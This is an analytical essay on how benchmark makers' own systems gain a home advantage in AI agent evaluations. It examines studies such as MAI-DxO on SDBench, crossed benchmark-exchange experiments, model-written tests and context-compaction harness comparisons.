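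Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness item, which doesn't apply to static benchmarks, pulls down the agent average. Their own scores contradict this, since the agent average would be 0.36 without it. The gap comes from the other items, especially cost and the exact version of the benchmark.

The sample is small, and a single auditor scored each paper once. For two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor relied on the abstract and the code repository because a web version of the paper failed to load. The auditor may therefore have given them some zeros for details that appear in the full papers.

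The audit measures disclosure, which is different from bias. A team could score a perfect 1.0 while testing its own agent on tasks written to suit that agent. A low score means outsiders would struggle to check, for instance, whether every system had the same tools and step limit.

### SDBench and MAI-DxO

Unlike the surveys, a study of a single agent can run the same language model with and without the agent. Nori, Daswani and colleagues did this at Microsoft AI in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), which introduced both a benchmark, SDBench, and a diagnostic agent, MAI-DxO.

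SDBench turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive exercise. The agent starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals only the findings the agent requests. If the agent orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which hinted to the agent that it was on the wrong track. Another model grades the diagnosis using a rubric that physicians wrote, and the software adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

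In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The benchmark scores accuracy and cost, and the panel has members assigned to both.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
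|---|---|---|
| Physicians (56 cases only) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The abstract mainly compares the agent's 80% accuracy with physicians' 20%. Almost all of that difference comes from o3, which was 78.6% accurate without the agent. The version of MAI-DxO with no budget limit added 3.3 points, or about ten cases out of 304, which was not statistically significant. Combining several panels added 6.9 points, which was significant. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models was 11 points. Microsoft AI wrote in its announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, that the agent "boosted the diagnostic performance of every model we tested", but as with o3, the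 gain for o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, was not statistically significant in the version without a budget limit.

The evidence that MAI-DxO lowers costs is statistically stronger, but the baseline was at a disadvantage. Its prompt instructed o3 to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis and did not mention cost, while MAI-DxO's panel included a member assigned to keep costs down. A fairer baseline would be o3 with an added instruction to avoid unnecessary tests. Some of the 40% saving might then disappear, and the rest would be better evidence that the panel itself reduces costs.

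Nori and colleagues chose their test cases more carefully. They ran no version of the agent on the 56 most recent cases until the methods were final, and used the other 248 for development. The agent performed about as well on the 56 cases as on the others and still outperformed the plain models, so its lead probably did not come from tuning to particular cases. Memorisation is also a less likely explanation, because most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

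The AI results in the table cover all 304 cases, including those used in development, whereas the physicians saw only the hidden ones. This difference probably doesn't favor the AI systems, which tended to do better on the hidden cases. A more serious limitation is that the hidden cases have the same source, gatekeeper, grader and price list as the rest. All the cases are hard ones chosen for teaching, and no patient is healthy or has a harmless complaint. An agent that suspected a rare disease in everyone might therefore do well on SDBench but badly in a clinic.

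The comparison with physicians is also limited. Of the 21 who took part, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online sources, partly because the original cases are online. The paper acknowledges that in ordinary practice they could have looked things up or referred the patient to a specialist. The 20% figure therefore applies to generalists working alone and from memory on cases that often call for a specialist.

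A year later, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used MAI-DxO in *GraphDx* as a baseline for their own diagnostic agent, in a simulator they had also built. On 200 cases from the medical question set MedQA, MAI-DxO made DeepSeek-V3 more accurate but raised the average cost from $1,062 to $2,460, whereas on SDBench it had lowered o3's costs. With the model Llama-3.3 it scored only 5.38 out of 10, and it also did poorly on 200 real hospital cases. Tan and colleagues suggest that MAI-DxO's elaborate prompts need a model that is very good at following instructions.

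The researchers' own agent beat MAI-DxO, but they had also built the test. Their comparison of MAI-DxO with the plain model is closer to neutral, like a comparison of methods A and B in a paper about method C. Even so, they may have configured MAI-DxO less carefully than Microsoft did. The models, cases, simulator and prices all differed from Microsoft's, so the results cast doubt on how widely the cost saving applies but don't show how much of it came from SDBench's design.

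### Safeguards in Brain Researcher

Builders can take steps to keep their system's assumptions out of the scoring. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents Brain Researcher, a harness for analysing brain scans. It gives a language model a registry of analysis tools, a database that links research findings, and rules about which analyses are acceptable. The team gave seven models 60 tasks each, with and without the harness. The models' first choice of tool and type of analysis was correct 23.3% of the time without it and 93.6% with it.

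The Brain Researcher team fixed the correct answer to each task before testing models with and without the system, so nobody could adjust the answers to suit the results. A co-author who does not develop the system helped choose the answers. Models without Brain Researcher cannot call its tools, so two language models and a person identified other software routes that should also count as correct. Three language models then graded the responses without being told which version had produced them.

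These precautions make deliberate or careless favouritism less likely, but the curator still had an interest in the paper's success. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the correct answers may share vocabulary with the tool registry. If they do, a model that can read the registry has access to some of the answer key's wording, even if the key was fixed in advance. Blind grading can also fail, because a response that calls one of Brain Researcher's tools can reveal which system produced it.

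The main comparison removes the registry, the database and the rules together, so it cannot show which of them produced the gain. In a further test, the models used the harness without directly querying the database and still chose an acceptable route in 362 of 420 attempts (86.2%). This suggests that the registry and rules account for much of the improvement. A useful extra baseline would be a model given only a plain list of the same tools. If it scored close to 90%, most of the benefit would come from knowing which tools exist.

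In a second benchmark, the models answered 50 questions and cited evidence for their claims. A claim counted only if graders could find the cited evidence and judged that it supported the claim. The success rate rose from 4.6% to 22.0%. The wording of the registry matters less here because graders checked citations against their sources. The gain was 17 points, compared with 70 on the first benchmark, but the two tests measure different skills, so the difference between the gains is not an estimate of the bias.

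### Developers whose own tests favoured a rival

Some developers publish benchmarks on which a competitor does better. CTXAgent's team reported that OpenAI's Codex had lower costs than CTXAgent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked above OpenAI's models on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, when OpenAI launched it in 2025.

These results show that developers sometimes publish tests on which their own systems lose, but they don't show that the tests were unbiased. A company's model could trail a rival by 20 points on the company's own test even if the test favoured that model by 10 points, in which case the true gap would be 30 points.

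A developer can also lose on one measure without undermining its sales pitch. A company that sells a cheap model, for example, can publish a test on which a rival solves more tasks, as long as its own model solves more per dollar. OpenAI had little need for its own model to lead on GDPval, since the benchmark was meant to track AI's progress on paid work in general. But researchers whose paper offers only a new agent may have nothing to publish if that agent loses.

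Outsiders can also tune their systems to a developer's benchmark by testing on it repeatedly. *MDIA* (2026) describes a medical agent that beat OpenAI's multi-agent system by 3.72 points on 525 samples from HealthBench Professional, as scored by OpenAI's published grader. The agent went through several versions, and the winning one scored 1.06 points higher than an earlier release. The winning version's score had a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the lead over OpenAI's system could be partly due to chance and to the choice of version.

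## Experiments that exchange benchmarks between their makers

Suppose two teams have each built an agent and a benchmark, and each reports that its own agent wins. In a crossed design, researchers check both claims by running both agents on both benchmarks. They do not need a neutral benchmark, because each team's benchmark is an outside test of the other team's agent.

### Calculating the home advantage

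In an invented example, the four scores are:

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 60 |
| Agent B | 65 | 70 |

Agent A leads by 15 points on its own makers' benchmark and trails by 10 on the other. The average home advantage is half the difference between these two results:

½ × [(80 − 65) − (60 − 70)] = 12.5 points

Suppose that each score is the sum of the agent's general ability, the easiness of the benchmark, and a home bonus if the same team built both. Subtracting one agent's score from the other's on the same benchmark cancels out the benchmark's easiness. Subtracting the difference on one benchmark from the difference on the other cancels out the agents' abilities. This leaves the sum of the two home bonuses, which is 25 points, or an average of 12.5 each.

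The four scores do not show how the 25 points divide between the agents. If each agent has a bonus of 12.5, agent A is really 2.5 points better. If the whole bonus belongs to agent A, agent B is 10 points better, and if it all belongs to agent B, agent A is 15 points better. With a third team that has its own agent and benchmark, the agents' scores on other teams' benchmarks would be enough to estimate each agent's ability and each benchmark's easiness, and therefore each home bonus separately.

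Real specialisation produces the same pattern. Agent A might be designed for jobs that take days and agent B for quick fixes. Each team would fill its benchmark with the kind of work its agent was designed for, so each agent would do better on its own team's benchmark. The 12.5 points would then reflect a real difference that users would want to know about. They become co-design bias when a team uses the result from its own benchmark to support a broader claim, such as that its agent is better at programming in general.

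Outsiders could investigate by writing their own long and short tasks. If agent A also leads on the outsiders' long tasks, it probably specialises in long tasks. If it doesn't, its advantage on its makers' benchmark probably comes from something narrower, such as the format of the tasks or the grader. Poor setup is another possible explanation, because whoever runs an agent on an unfamiliar benchmark may configure it less well than its makers would.

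### The cross-design validation experiment

Surveys had found that new methods tend to do worse in later comparisons than in the papers that introduced them. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) investigated why by exchanging the tests of four published methods for analysing biological data. They accepted only papers with public, working code that reproduced the published results. Most candidates failed this requirement, and the team stopped searching once it had two papers for each of two tasks.

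The first task was to sort cancer patients into subtypes using three kinds of molecular measurement. The makers of a method called PINSPlus had tested it against three rivals on 34 datasets, most of them for different cancers, and checked whether the resulting groups of patients differed in survival. The makers of NEMO had tested it against nine rivals on ten datasets, and checked for differences in clinical features, such as the spread of the tumour, as well as in survival. Both teams took their data from the same public archive.

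The second task was to find genes whose activity differs between two conditions. The makers of SFMEB and MBCdeg had both relied mainly on simulated data, in which the right answer is known. The experiment used 15 of the SFMEB team's simulation settings and 24 of the MBCdeg team's.

Nießl and her co-authors first reran the original tests. The PINSPlus results matched the published ones except for one figure for a rival. The NEMO results differed slightly, and two of the nine rivals would not run. In the SFMEB test, a software default had inverted some rivals' scores, making them look better than they were. Correcting this error increased SFMEB's lead. All four methods still did well on their makers' tests.

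The team then exchanged the tests within each pair. It chose the methods' settings before seeing any results, and mostly kept the ones from the original papers.

| Method | On its own makers' test | On the other makers' test |
|---|---|---|
| PINSPlus | Clearly best of four methods, with significant survival differences in 25 of 34 datasets | Among the worst three of eight methods at finding survival differences |
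| NEMO | Best at finding survival differences, tied for best on clinical differences | Best of four methods, with significant survival differences in 16 of 34 datasets |
| SFMEB | First in 13 of 15 settings | Behind every rival in 17 of 24 settings, clearly first in 5 |
| MBCdeg | Generally good, but failed in some settings where many genes differed | Behind every rival in 10 of 15 settings, second in 4 |

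Three of the four methods did worse on other makers' tests than on their own makers' tests. As in the invented example, PINSPlus and NEMO each found more survival differences than the other on its own makers' test.

The team next exchanged the datasets, competing methods and metrics separately, and the datasets made the most difference. PINSPlus ranked first for survival on its own makers' datasets, regardless of the competing methods and metric, but was among the worst on the NEMO team's datasets.

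This is surprising because all ten cancers in the NEMO test were also in the PINSPlus test, where PINSPlus had found a significant survival difference for nine of them. The main cause was probably how the two teams had prepared the data, which came from the same archive. For one type of lung cancer, the PINSPlus team's dataset had 110 patients and the NEMO team's had 341. The NEMO team had also kept only the 5,000 most variable measurements of DNA methylation, a chemical modification of DNA, while some of the PINSPlus team's datasets had more than 370,000.

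Nießl and colleagues discuss possible causes of such declines. Researchers may choose a test that suits their method, often without meaning to, or keep adjusting the method until it suits the test. Outsiders may also run the method less skilfully than its makers would. For example, the experimenters did not rescale the NEMO team's data before running PINSPlus on it, but the makers of PINSPlus might have.

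The remaining cause is specialisation. Most methods for finding differences in gene activity must first adjust the data to make samples comparable, and this adjustment can go wrong. SFMEB does not need the adjustment, and its makers had included data on which the adjustment tends to fail. SFMEB could not benefit from this strength under the MBCdeg team's settings. The experiment cannot show how much each cause contributed.

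NEMO, the method that held up, was unusual in that its makers had tested it with a design from their own earlier comparison of existing methods. They therefore had less opportunity to tailor the test to NEMO. This fits the idea that fixing a test in advance reduces bias, although one method is very little evidence.

Four methods are also too few to show that home advantages are common. If exchanging tests were equally likely to help or harm a method, at least three of the four would decline about 31% of the time. Methods that start at or near first place also have little room to rise. The experiment is more useful for showing that a home advantage can be large and can come from details of data preparation that few readers would check.

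### Rankings that move without a home team

Rankings can change a great deal even when the people designing the test have no favourite. Nießl and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison, intended to be neutral, of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients will survive. They combined nine selections of datasets, two metrics, four ways of handling missing results (which occur when a method fails to run) and four ways of summarising results across datasets, which gave 288 versions of the comparison. Across these versions, almost any method could reach almost any rank.

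Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one version. Even a baseline that ignores all information about the individual patient ranked as high as third.

An honest researcher would not try all 288 versions in search of a good result, so the team also simulated a more realistic search. For each method, it started from the original analysis, went through the four choices one at a time, and kept whichever option helped that method most. Eight methods reached the best rank they had achieved in any of the 288 versions, and three more came within one place of it. All but two of the methods needed at most two changes.

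The choices of metric and datasets affected the rankings most, and the handling of missing results affected them least. One metric measured only whether a method put patients in the right order of risk, while the other also measured whether its predicted probabilities were accurate. Rankings were more stable under the first metric and when the comparison used more datasets.

Many of the methods performed almost equally well, so small changes reordered them. Rankings with larger gaps would be more stable. Even so, the study suggests caution about any single crossed table, because two benchmarks by neutral authors would also favour different systems to some extent. If someone arbitrarily assigned each system a home benchmark, the calculated home advantage would be positive about half the time. Evidence of bias therefore has to come from a pattern across many pairs of systems and benchmarks.

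### Models that write and grade tests

Language models make larger crossed experiments practical because each model can write a test and take all the others. In the translation study by Xu and colleagues, each of three models ranked first on its own benchmark. To isolate the effect of writing the test, the researchers used an independent program as the grader. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written passages.

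The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other two models' tests, averaged over translation from four languages into English.

| Model | Writes the passages only | Grades only | Writes and grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Letting a model grade the test as well as write it increased the bias greatly for Claude and only slightly for GPT-4.1. The effects of writing and grading do not simply add up, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini showed more bias when they only graded than when they did both. Xu and colleagues caution that the grading-only figures are not directly comparable with the others because the passages were different. All the figures are also relative, because the baseline is the rival models' tests, which favour the rivals.

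Part of the writing bias came from models choosing passages they could translate well. When Gemini had to supply a translation along with each passage it wrote in Bemba, a language spoken mainly in Zambia, the error score for translations of its passages fell from 8.5 to 2.7. But the bias persisted when models wrote passages without supplying translations. In languages they handle poorly, models tend to produce repetitive text, and the kind of repetition differs between models. About 22% of Gemini's passages in Bemba and Aymara, a South American language, contained heavy repetition. Gemini was somewhat better than the other two models at removing this repetition when translating the passages.

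A home advantage can therefore arise unintentionally from the writer's habits. More varied passages reduced it. The researchers compared the 50 most varied of each model's 200 passages with the 50 least varied, again using the independent grader. From the least to the most varied passages, the bias fell from 0.24 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude.

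The bias was also small or absent when the models wrote English passages for translation into Bemba or Aymara. In another experiment, the models wrote and graded general questions for chatbots. With English and Korean questions, Gemini and Claude showed almost no bias, but GPT-4.1 still ranked itself about 0.2 places higher than its rivals ranked it, much the same as with Bemba questions. Writing in a language that models handle well can therefore reduce the bias, but does not always do so. Tasks for agents might reflect other tendencies of the model that writes them, such as the tools or file layouts it tends to use.

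A model can influence a test without writing it. Steinberg and Gal (2026) used AI reviewers' verdicts to help decide which tasks to keep in *MOSAIC-Bench*, a security test for coding agents, so the rates at which reviewers miss flaws partly reflect that selection.

### Own-family questions in BenchBench

In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had language models write nearly 17,000 exam questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Each model received an outline of the topics in an existing benchmark, with quotas for difficulty and question format. A panel of models then answered all the questions. The main results exclude questions that automatic checks or AI judges flagged as faulty.

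Eight models from different companies wrote computer science questions in English, and 12 models answered them. Models did not consistently score higher on questions written by themselves or by a model from the same family. GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on questions by a GPT model than on others, but Claude scored 9.1 points lower on its own questions than on others.

Zheng and colleagues warn that these gaps may only reflect how hard each model's questions were. The crossed design allows a rough correction by subtracting the same gap for the whole panel of 12 models. If all the models score low on Claude's questions, Claude's own low score on them is little evidence of anything specific to Claude.

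| Model family | Own questions minus others' questions (points) | Same gap for the whole panel | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

The correction is approximate, partly because the panel's figures cover only questions that software could mark objectively. The remaining differences are also rounded. Even so, correcting for difficulty changes the results. Qwen3 did worse on its own questions than on others' questions, but they were even harder for the panel as a whole, so Qwen3 did slightly better on them than their difficulty would predict. After the correction, the difference is at most 1.2 points in either direction for every family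 except Claude. Claude's questions were unusually hard for Claude itself, and the study doesn't explain why.

These results cannot rule out a small home advantage. Several families had only one model answering about 250 of its own questions, which gives a standard error of roughly 2 points. A real advantage of 2 points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The models in BenchBench also had fewer opportunities to fit the test than an agent's developers usually have. The models wrote exam questions from someone else's outline, and nobody then adjusted the models to do better on those questions. Even if the effect is small here, it could be much larger when a team spends months developing an agent and its benchmark together.

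### Separating the developers of methods and tests

Researchers can also try to prevent the home advantage instead of measuring it. *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe, 2026) proposes this for statistics, where researchers who introduce a new method usually also write the simulations that test it. A field would collect its existing methods, simulations and metrics into one shared benchmark. Anyone with a new method would run it on the existing simulations, and anyone with a new simulation would run all the existing methods on it. The benchmark would store every result, so nobody would have to set up a rival's method again.

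Developers could still use their own simulations to show that a new idea works at all. They would need the shared benchmark to support stronger claims, such as that their method is better than the alternatives.

One prototype benchmark tests methods that correct for publication bias, the tendency of studies with favourable results to get published more often. It combines four sets of simulations from earlier papers. One newly added method, p-uniform*, performed well on two of the sets and erratically on the other two. A paper that used only the first two sets could have presented the method as a clear success.

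Pooling tests in this way reduces a home advantage without removing it. If four sets of simulations count equally and a method has a 12-point home advantage on one of them, its average still rises by 3 points. At least one of the four sets came from a paper that also introduced a method. A newcomer who follows the rules has no home set, so they get no such advantage.

The prototype also shows how hard it is to keep every part of a test separate from the people behind the methods. The paper discloses that Bartoš helped develop RoBMA, one of the compared methods. Other researchers wrote all the simulations, but his team added some of the metrics. One of these compares how often a method detects an effect that exists with how often it reports one that doesn't. Every method except RoBMA did poorly on it. The metric is sensible, and RoBMA's result may well reflect a real strength, but it would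 be more convincing if people with no stake in any of the methods had chosen the metric.

Bartoš and colleagues acknowledge several unsolved problems. The benchmark's maintainers may not be impartial, and developers may tune their methods to its overall ranking. Contributors can shift that ranking by adding many similar simulations. Running every existing method on each new simulation can also take a lot of computation, although running them on a random sample of the simulated datasets would give a rough estimate.

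Some of these problems would be worse for agents. The proposal makes all the simulated data public so that anyone can check and extend the results. If an agent benchmark did the same, developers could tune their agents to its tasks, and the separation between the two groups would lose much of its value. Keeping some tasks secret would reduce this risk, but outsiders could not check those tasks for errors or signs that they favour a particular design.

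## Synthetic tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones

Testing methods on each other's benchmarks can show that a method does better on its makers' test, but often not which part of the method or test is responsible. A synthetic dependency task is narrower because it is designed so that an agent can succeed only if one particular mechanism works, such as retaining a fact after the agent's context is compacted.

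### Building a dependency task

The designer gives the agent a piece of information, fills the next part of the session with other work, and then sets a step that needs the information. For example, a user might mention that a test server listens on port 8417, have the agent solve 25 programming exercises, and then ask for the port number.

The designer controls the distance between the fact and the question. In the CTXAgent benchmark, this distance ranges from 3 to 90 turns, and up to 200 in the longest session. Distance alone does not test compaction, because a large context window may still contain the original message. Busch and colleagues therefore monitored the size of every request to the model and recorded whether a compaction occurred between the fact and the question.

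The designer also has to block other ways of getting the answer, so the CTXAgent test software deletes the files that contain random codes. The team also checked whether agents used tools while answering memory questions and found that they never did. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) warns that questions repeating the words of the planted fact make memory look better than it is, and recommends questions that connect to the fact only by meaning.

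More elaborate designs can show why an agent got an answer wrong. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) generate conversations that run over 50 to 200 sessions, in which some facts change and others are similar enough to be confused with them. Their software records which facts each answer depends on, so it can compute the right answer at any point. When an agent gets a question wrong, the team asks it again with perfect search over the agent's own memory store. If the agent now answers correctly, its search was at fault. If it still fails, the team gives it the original passages of conversation. If it then succeeds, the memory system never stored the information properly. Otherwise, the model could not use the facts it was given.

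### How the designer sets the size of the effect

This control makes dependency tasks useful for studying a mechanism, but the designer also decides how often the mechanism matters. The software from Zhu and colleagues has settings for the number of sessions, competing facts, revisions and links between facts. *AMA-Bench* (2026) lengthens its synthetic tasks by enlarging a map or nesting more dependencies, and *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) does so by inserting intermediate steps. Such settings let researchers see how performance changes with difficulty, but no particular value represents ordinary use.

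An invented example shows how much one setting can matter. Suppose that a new memory system recalls 98% of planted facts and a competing system recalls 90%. An agent passes a task only if it recalls every fact the task requires, and each recall succeeds or fails independently of the others.

| Facts needed per task | New system passes | Rival passes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 90.0% | 8.0 |
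| 5 | 90.4% | 59.0% | 31.3 |
| 10 | 81.7% | 34.9% | 46.8 |
| 50 | 36.4% | 0.5% | 35.9 |

The two memories are the same in every row. Requiring ten facts per task instead of one lets a designer report an advantage almost six times as large, even before choosing what share of the benchmark to give to memory tasks. The recall rates of 98% and 90% are more informative than the pass rates because they don't depend on how many facts each task requires.

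### CTXAgent with and without its context tools

CTXAgent gives the model two tools for managing its own context. One replaces a long stretch of history with a summary the model writes, usually when a task is finished. The other replaces individual tool results with one-line notes. Every model gets the same paragraph of instructions on when to use these tools, which includes the sentence "Facts the user stated and standing instructions must survive both."

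The benchmark tests for these same two things, along with the codes from deleted files. Users would want an agent to remember them anyway, but the match between the instructions and the test is a clear example of how co-design can enter a study.

Each of the three main sessions, called mixed sessions, is one continuous chat of 101 to 115 turns. It contains 34 Python exercises and six or seven science problems from an existing benchmark, SciCode. Each science problem has several steps, and later steps call functions that the agent wrote in earlier ones. Among these tasks, the test software inserts 20 to 23 facts and codes for the agent to remember. It also sets two standing rules, one of which is to end every reply with a particular reference code.

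The table gives the results of the ablation on these sessions, with seven models. Without the context tools, the history simply kept growing.

| Model | Cost per session with tools | Cost without tools | Science steps solved with tools (of 80) | Steps solved without tools (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.80 | $8.37 | 77 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $4.50 | $5.37 | 65 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2.71 | $2.72 | 50 | 49 |
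| Claude Fable 5.1 | $19.46 | $19.14 | 70 | 69 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5.03 | $7.30 | 71 | 72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $31.61 | $60.39 | 71 | 76 |
| Muse Wonder | $17.16 | $14.35 | 53 | 56 |

The tools cut costs by 31% to 48% for Opus, Sol and Astra. Haiku and Muse Wonder never used the summary tool in these sessions, and Muse Wonder cost 20% more with the tools available. Across all seven models, agents solved 457 of 560 steps with the tools and 475 without them, so the savings may have come with a small loss of quality. Some of this loss is probably due to chance, since Sonnet solved eight fewer steps with the tools but compacted its history in only one of the three sessions.

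Five of the models also did three harder sessions, which included tasks from the programming benchmarks SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 4.0. They solved 168 of 255 items with the tools and 167 without them. Costs fell for four models and rose by 15% for Sonnet.

The savings also depend on prices. Model providers charge less for cached text, which they have recently processed and can reuse, and the discount varies. Astra and Fable both kept their contexts small in the mixed sessions, but Astra's bill fell by 48% while Fable's rose by 2%, largely because Fable's cached text was already cheap. At Opus's discount, the savings would have been 26% for Astra and 17% for Fable.

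### Why the planted facts did not rank the harnesses

Busch and colleagues then compared CTXAgent with Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, an open-source harness. The harnesses barely differed in recall. Across all these sessions, the only failure to recall a planted fact or code was by OpenCode in a hard session. Recall was this high even though some histories had been compacted. In the mixed sessions with Opus, 507 of the memory checks on CTXAgent came after at least one compaction.

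CTXAgent's instructions matched the planted facts, but this gave it no visible advantage in recall, because Claude Code and Codex recalled the same facts with their own instructions.

The planted items may have been too easy to keep. A short fact or code takes up little room in a summary, and a strong model can probably guess that a user who states one will want it later. The hard sessions also asked for the names of functions the agent had written earlier, which nobody had told it to remember, and agents got these right too. Other information is harder to preserve. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), agents analyse data over many turns and have to recover the state of an analysis instead of a single code. Their accuracy fell as the earliest turn needed for an answer moved further back, although questions that reach further back may also be harder in other ways.

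*What to Keep, What to Forget* suggests asking, after a compaction, about held-out facts from the history and comparing the results with the compaction method's prediction of what it kept. Such a test could distinguish between harnesses that all retain what a user explicitly told them.

### The cost results for Opus and Sol

Nearly all the harnesses solved about the same number of tasks with a given model, so they differed mainly in cost. With Opus 5.5, CTXAgent cost 34% or 49% less than Claude Code, depending on Claude Code's settings. These figures come from only three mixed sessions, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the most expensive CTXAgent session cost $4.92 and the cheapest Claude Code session cost $7.01.

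Managing the context may not have produced the whole saving. The team also ran short chats containing one or two science problems and no planted facts. With Opus, neither CTXAgent nor Claude Code compacted anything in these chats, and each solved 78 of 86 steps, but CTXAgent cost 21% less. This is probably because Claude Code sends more fixed text with each request. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, put its initial prompt at about 20,000 tokens. On the hard sessions, OpenCode with Opus cost about the same as CTXAgent, even though OpenCode compacts only when its context window fills up.

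The structure of the sessions may also favour CTXAgent. In a chat that moves through dozens of unrelated exercises, an agent has many chances to discard finished work safely. It would have much less history to discard if the programmer opened a new chat for every task.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, CTXAgent cost 16% more than Codex on the mixed sessions. Most of the difference came from the longest session, of 212 turns, which cost $26.29 with CTXAgent and $12.14 with Codex. With CTXAgent, Sol wrote very long summaries, and its total output was five times as long as with Codex. Each harness ran this session only once with Sol, so the size of the gap is uncertain. CTXAgent was cheaper in one of the other two sessions.

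The Sol results also show why an ablation and a comparison with rivals can disagree. On the mixed sessions, the context tools reduced Sol's cost by 31%, but CTXAgent was still more expensive than Codex. The ablation only compares using the tools with letting the history grow, so it cannot show that they save more than another company's method. The harness comparison does include another company's method, but the products also differ in many other ways.

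### Context Window Lifecycle

*Beyond Compaction* introduces Context Window Lifecycle (CWL), which explicitly tracks dependencies. The agent labels each stretch of its work as exploration, such as reading files, or action, such as editing them. When it starts an action, it lists the explorations the action relies on. If the history grows too long, a fixed procedure removes material without asking the model for a summary. It removes the oldest actions first, because their results usually remain on disk, and keeps each exploration until every action that relied on it has been removed.

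In their main test, Semenov and Dorofeev ran the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which don't depend on one another, in a single session with history limited to 80,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 solved 68.25% of the tasks on average over five runs, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own fresh session. On three other benchmarks, single-session results were at most three points higher or lower than those from fresh sessions.

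This test is good evidence that an agent using CWL can work through a very long session without the accumulated history hurting its performance. But it provides no evidence that tracking dependencies helps, because starting a fresh session for each task, which discards all earlier history, worked just as well. A much simpler method that wiped the history after each task would therefore have matched CWL.

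Even within a task, this kind of test can hide lost information. When the researchers lowered the limit to about 50,000 tokens, CWL removed material that the agent still needed. The agent explored the same files again and its accuracy didn't fall, but tasks took up to twice as long. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* describes agents recovering information from files in the same way on more realistic tasks.

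A separate case study does use dependent tasks. The researchers wrote their own sequences of three or four changes to each of three open-source projects: the drawing program Excalidraw, the database Redis and the Linux kernel. In the Linux sequence, for example, the agent adds a function that summarises a running process and then makes its output available as a file. They ran each sequence once with CWL and once with ordinary compaction in the same harness.

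Both methods completed the Excalidraw and Redis sequences and the first three of the four Linux tasks. In the second Linux task, the run with ordinary compaction had lost details of the earlier code and took extra steps to find them again, while CWL had kept them. In the last task, CWL got stuck in a loop and finished only after a person helped. Overall, CWL cost 23% less than ordinary compaction.

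The Linux example shows how the mechanism can help. Both conditions used the same harness and model, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But each condition was run only once, and ordinary variation between runs could explain some or all of the 23%. The researchers also chose tasks in which remembering earlier code would be useful, so the study cannot be used to estimate how often such cases arise. They call it a qualitative case study and plan larger evaluations.

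### APIFlow-Bench and chains of 20 subtasks

Benchmark makers can reduce one source of bias by not entering their own system. For *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models in the same standard harness. They work at Postman, which makes software for developers who use APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange requests and data. In a typical task, a request fails because a login has expired, and the agent must renew the login, fetch a reading and report it.

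The benchmark has 13 simulated services. A language model wrote the subtasks for each service in order, starting each one from the state the previous one left. Some subtasks produce an identifier that a later one needs. To test such a dependency, the team runs the reference solution to the last subtask without running the earlier ones, and it must fail.

The 19 models succeeded 92.9% of the time on single subtasks and 60.9% of the time on chains of 20. The success rate on chains rose to 74.4% when Wan and colleagues excluded two that no model ever passed. The graders for those two chains check intermediate steps that the instructions don't mention. A reference solution passes these checks, so the chains are possible, but Wan and colleagues don't determine whether they are very hard or unfairly described.

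The fall from 92.9% to 74.4% comes almost entirely from two of the nine remaining chains, which agents passed only 4.2% and 17.9% of the time. The pass rate for the other seven works out at about 92.5%, practically the same as for single subtasks. In nearly all the failures on the two difficult chains, the agent left the service in the correct state but then reported a wrong or incomplete answer. A better memory might have helped with some of these, but the results don't show that agents failed because they lost track over long chains.

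Testing more models cannot settle the question when there are so few chains. Postman's *APIFlow-Bench 1.0 Leaderboard* has since grown to 24 models and 1,320 attempts at chains of 20, but those attempts still cover only 11 tasks.

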